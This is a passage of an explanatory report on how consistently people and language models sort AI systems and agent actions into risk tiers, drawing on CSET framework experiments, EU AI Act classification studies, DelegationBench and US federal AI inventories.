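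Framework B is a better comparison, because CSET tested it alongside Framework C on the same eight systems. Its labels, "significant", "some" and "minimal", are hardly more descriptive than "high", "medium" and "low", yet individuals were about as accurate with it as with Framework C. Framework C's greater consistency came mostly from the impact ratings, for which both frameworks used the same three labels. Descriptive labels are probably still worth using, since they take no extra effort, but the experiment doesn't show that they help much.

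The evidence for a rubric, a short table summarising the levels, is stronger because CSET tested it separately. Everyone in the first round used Framework A, but only some could consult a rubric while classifying. Those without it matched the experts on 43% of their ratings, significantly less than those with it. Even with the rubric, pairs of people agreed on the autonomy level of a search-and-rescue system only 28% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random choices among four levels.

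### Online workers and contested answers

The participants were online workers in the United States, and only 13% reported high familiarity with AI. They took about 11 minutes on average for the whole survey and couldn't ask the system's owner questions. A company's reviewers would have more time and information, and might agree with each other more. CSET also surveyed 11 US government staff, a group too small to be conclusive. They did slightly better overall but showed the same gap, with consistent answers on 57% of impact ratings and 29% of autonomy ratings.

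The choice of systems may have made impact look easier to judge than it usually is. Most people can tell that missile defence is dangerous and that the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero is not. An insurer has to compare less obvious cases, such as a tool that drafts letters and one that summarises claims. With only eight systems, changing one or two ratings would also noticeably alter the percentages.

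The expert answers are open to dispute. Usually three to five experts classified each system, some of them from CSET or the OECD group that helped develop the frameworks. They sometimes disagreed, and CSET merged their views into one answer. With Framework D, 76% of participants rated a program that predicts drug interactions as having medium autonomy, while the experts' answer was low. The participants agreed with one another unusually well, so it isn't obvious that they, rather than the experts, were wrong.

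All of these systems predate today's generative AI. Most did one fixed task, whereas a current assistant may summarise a file, recommend a payout and send the money in a single session. That probably makes its role harder to label, unless the reviewer has a precise description of the use case.

### Company systems under the EU AI Act

Later studies mostly concern the EU AI Act. In March 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the law, the German organisation appliedAI published *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, an attempt to apply the drafts to AI systems used in companies. The study covered 106 systems, according to appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* (2024). It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and the other 40% were unclear, so the true share of high-risk systems could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%.

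This work is now mainly of historical interest. The appliedAI Institute for Europe notes that it predates the exemptions in Article 6(3) and that missing details about some systems contributed to the unclear results. The figures also measure how often one group of classifiers couldn't decide, not how often two groups would disagree.

The final law is still hard for non-lawyers to apply. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) had 78 employees of a large industrial company classify AI systems with an online questionnaire. Of the 67 who used the finished version, 21 struggled with particular questions. Nine of them named the question about whether other EU product laws require an outside assessment. In the pilot, several people misjudged whether a system was prohibited because they imagined how someone might misuse it instead of considering its intended purpose.

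Participants classified different systems, so the study can't show how often they would have agreed. But Schnitzer and colleagues found that people consulted definitions and examples more than any other help, which fits CSET's result for the rubric.

### Language models as classifiers

A company could use language models to apply one set of sorting instructions to thousands of systems. In *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (appliedAI Institute for Europe, 2026), five models voted on the risk tier of each of 2,451 AI uses at 628 German startups. Two human reviewers then checked the labels, and each startup received the tier of its riskiest use.

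The reviewers couldn't classify 69 startups, often because the tier depended on details missing from public descriptions. For example, software that plans work shifts may be low-risk if it uses predicted customer numbers, but high-risk if it uses employees' personal characteristics. Of the other 559 startups, the reviewers kept the models' label for 501, or 90%. In 49 of the 58 corrections, they changed the label from high-risk to low-risk.

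The 90% probably overstates how well people and models would agree independently, because the reviewers saw the models' label first. They never raised a startup to high-risk when the models rated it lower. The models may have identified every high-risk startup, but reviewers prone to automation bias would produce the same result by accepting labels that were too low. Hiding the models' labels from reviewers for a random sample of startups would help distinguish these explanations.

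A smaller test also found that a model tended to overestimate risk. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, 2026) used one language model to write 339 descriptions of AI systems, each meant to fit a particular risk tier. A smaller model then read relevant passages of the law and assigned the tiers. It correctly identified 89% of the prohibited systems and 88% of the high-risk ones, but only 29% of the minimal-risk ones, most of which it apparently rated as limited risk.

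This result measures agreement between two models more than legal accuracy, because a model also wrote the descriptions used as the answer key. The mistakes are less dangerous than missing a high-risk system, but they would waste reviewers' time.

### Agreement about single actions

Reviewers still disagree when given the narrower task of sorting an agent's actions one at a time. In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three computer science students judged 156 proposed actions by AI agents, such as moving a file to the trash or deleting it permanently. For each, they chose whether the agent should act, ask permission, request a missing fact or refuse. All three chose the same response for only 79 actions, or 51%.

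Some of the students' disagreement was about why the agent should hold back. On the simpler question of whether it should act at all, their agreement was 0.54 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The benchmark deliberately includes borderline cases, so people would probably agree more about everyday actions.

Ten language models matched the students' majority answer between 51% and 73% of the time. When two students agreed, the third matched them 74% to 80% of the time, depending on the student. Models could also change their answers when Pochampally presented the same decision differently. How often one model chose to act varied by 52.5 percentage points across five equivalent formats. A company that uses a model to sort actions should therefore test several wordings before trusting the result.

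AI experts also disagree with one another. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 AI experts rated how much human involvement work tasks would need, with at least two rating each task. Their agreement was 0.51 on the same measure, even though the researchers added reviews where ratings were far apart. The scales differ too much to tell whether the experts or the students agreed more, but neither group came close to full agreement.

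### One tool, two classifications

US federal agencies provide evidence from real decisions. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) compares what agencies reported about the same AI uses in different years. PATTERN, a tool that scores a person's risk of reoffending, appears twice in the 2025 inventory. The Office of Justice Programs classified it as high-impact, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not.

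Both offices could be right if they use the scores differently. A change of label is harder to defend when nothing else appears to have changed. The Department of Justice described the outputs of LexisNexis Accurint identically in 2024 and 2025, but moved the system out of the top category. It explained the move with the same standard sentence it used for all 32 of its systems in the "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact" category.

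Das and colleagues matched 272 uses across all agencies that were in the top categories in 2024. In 2025, 44 of them (16%) were no longer there. The White House had merged two categories into one by then, but the new category covered the same kinds of effects. Agencies moved 28 of the 44 directly to "not high-impact", which required no justification, and gave no reason for 18 of these. Some of the changes may have been sensible corrections, but the public can't tell which.

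An organisation can check its own consistency with less effort by having two reviewers sort the same 20 proposals independently. Where they disagree, it should compare their reasons and add those cases to its definitions as worked examples. It should also record the reason whenever someone later moves a system to a lower tier.
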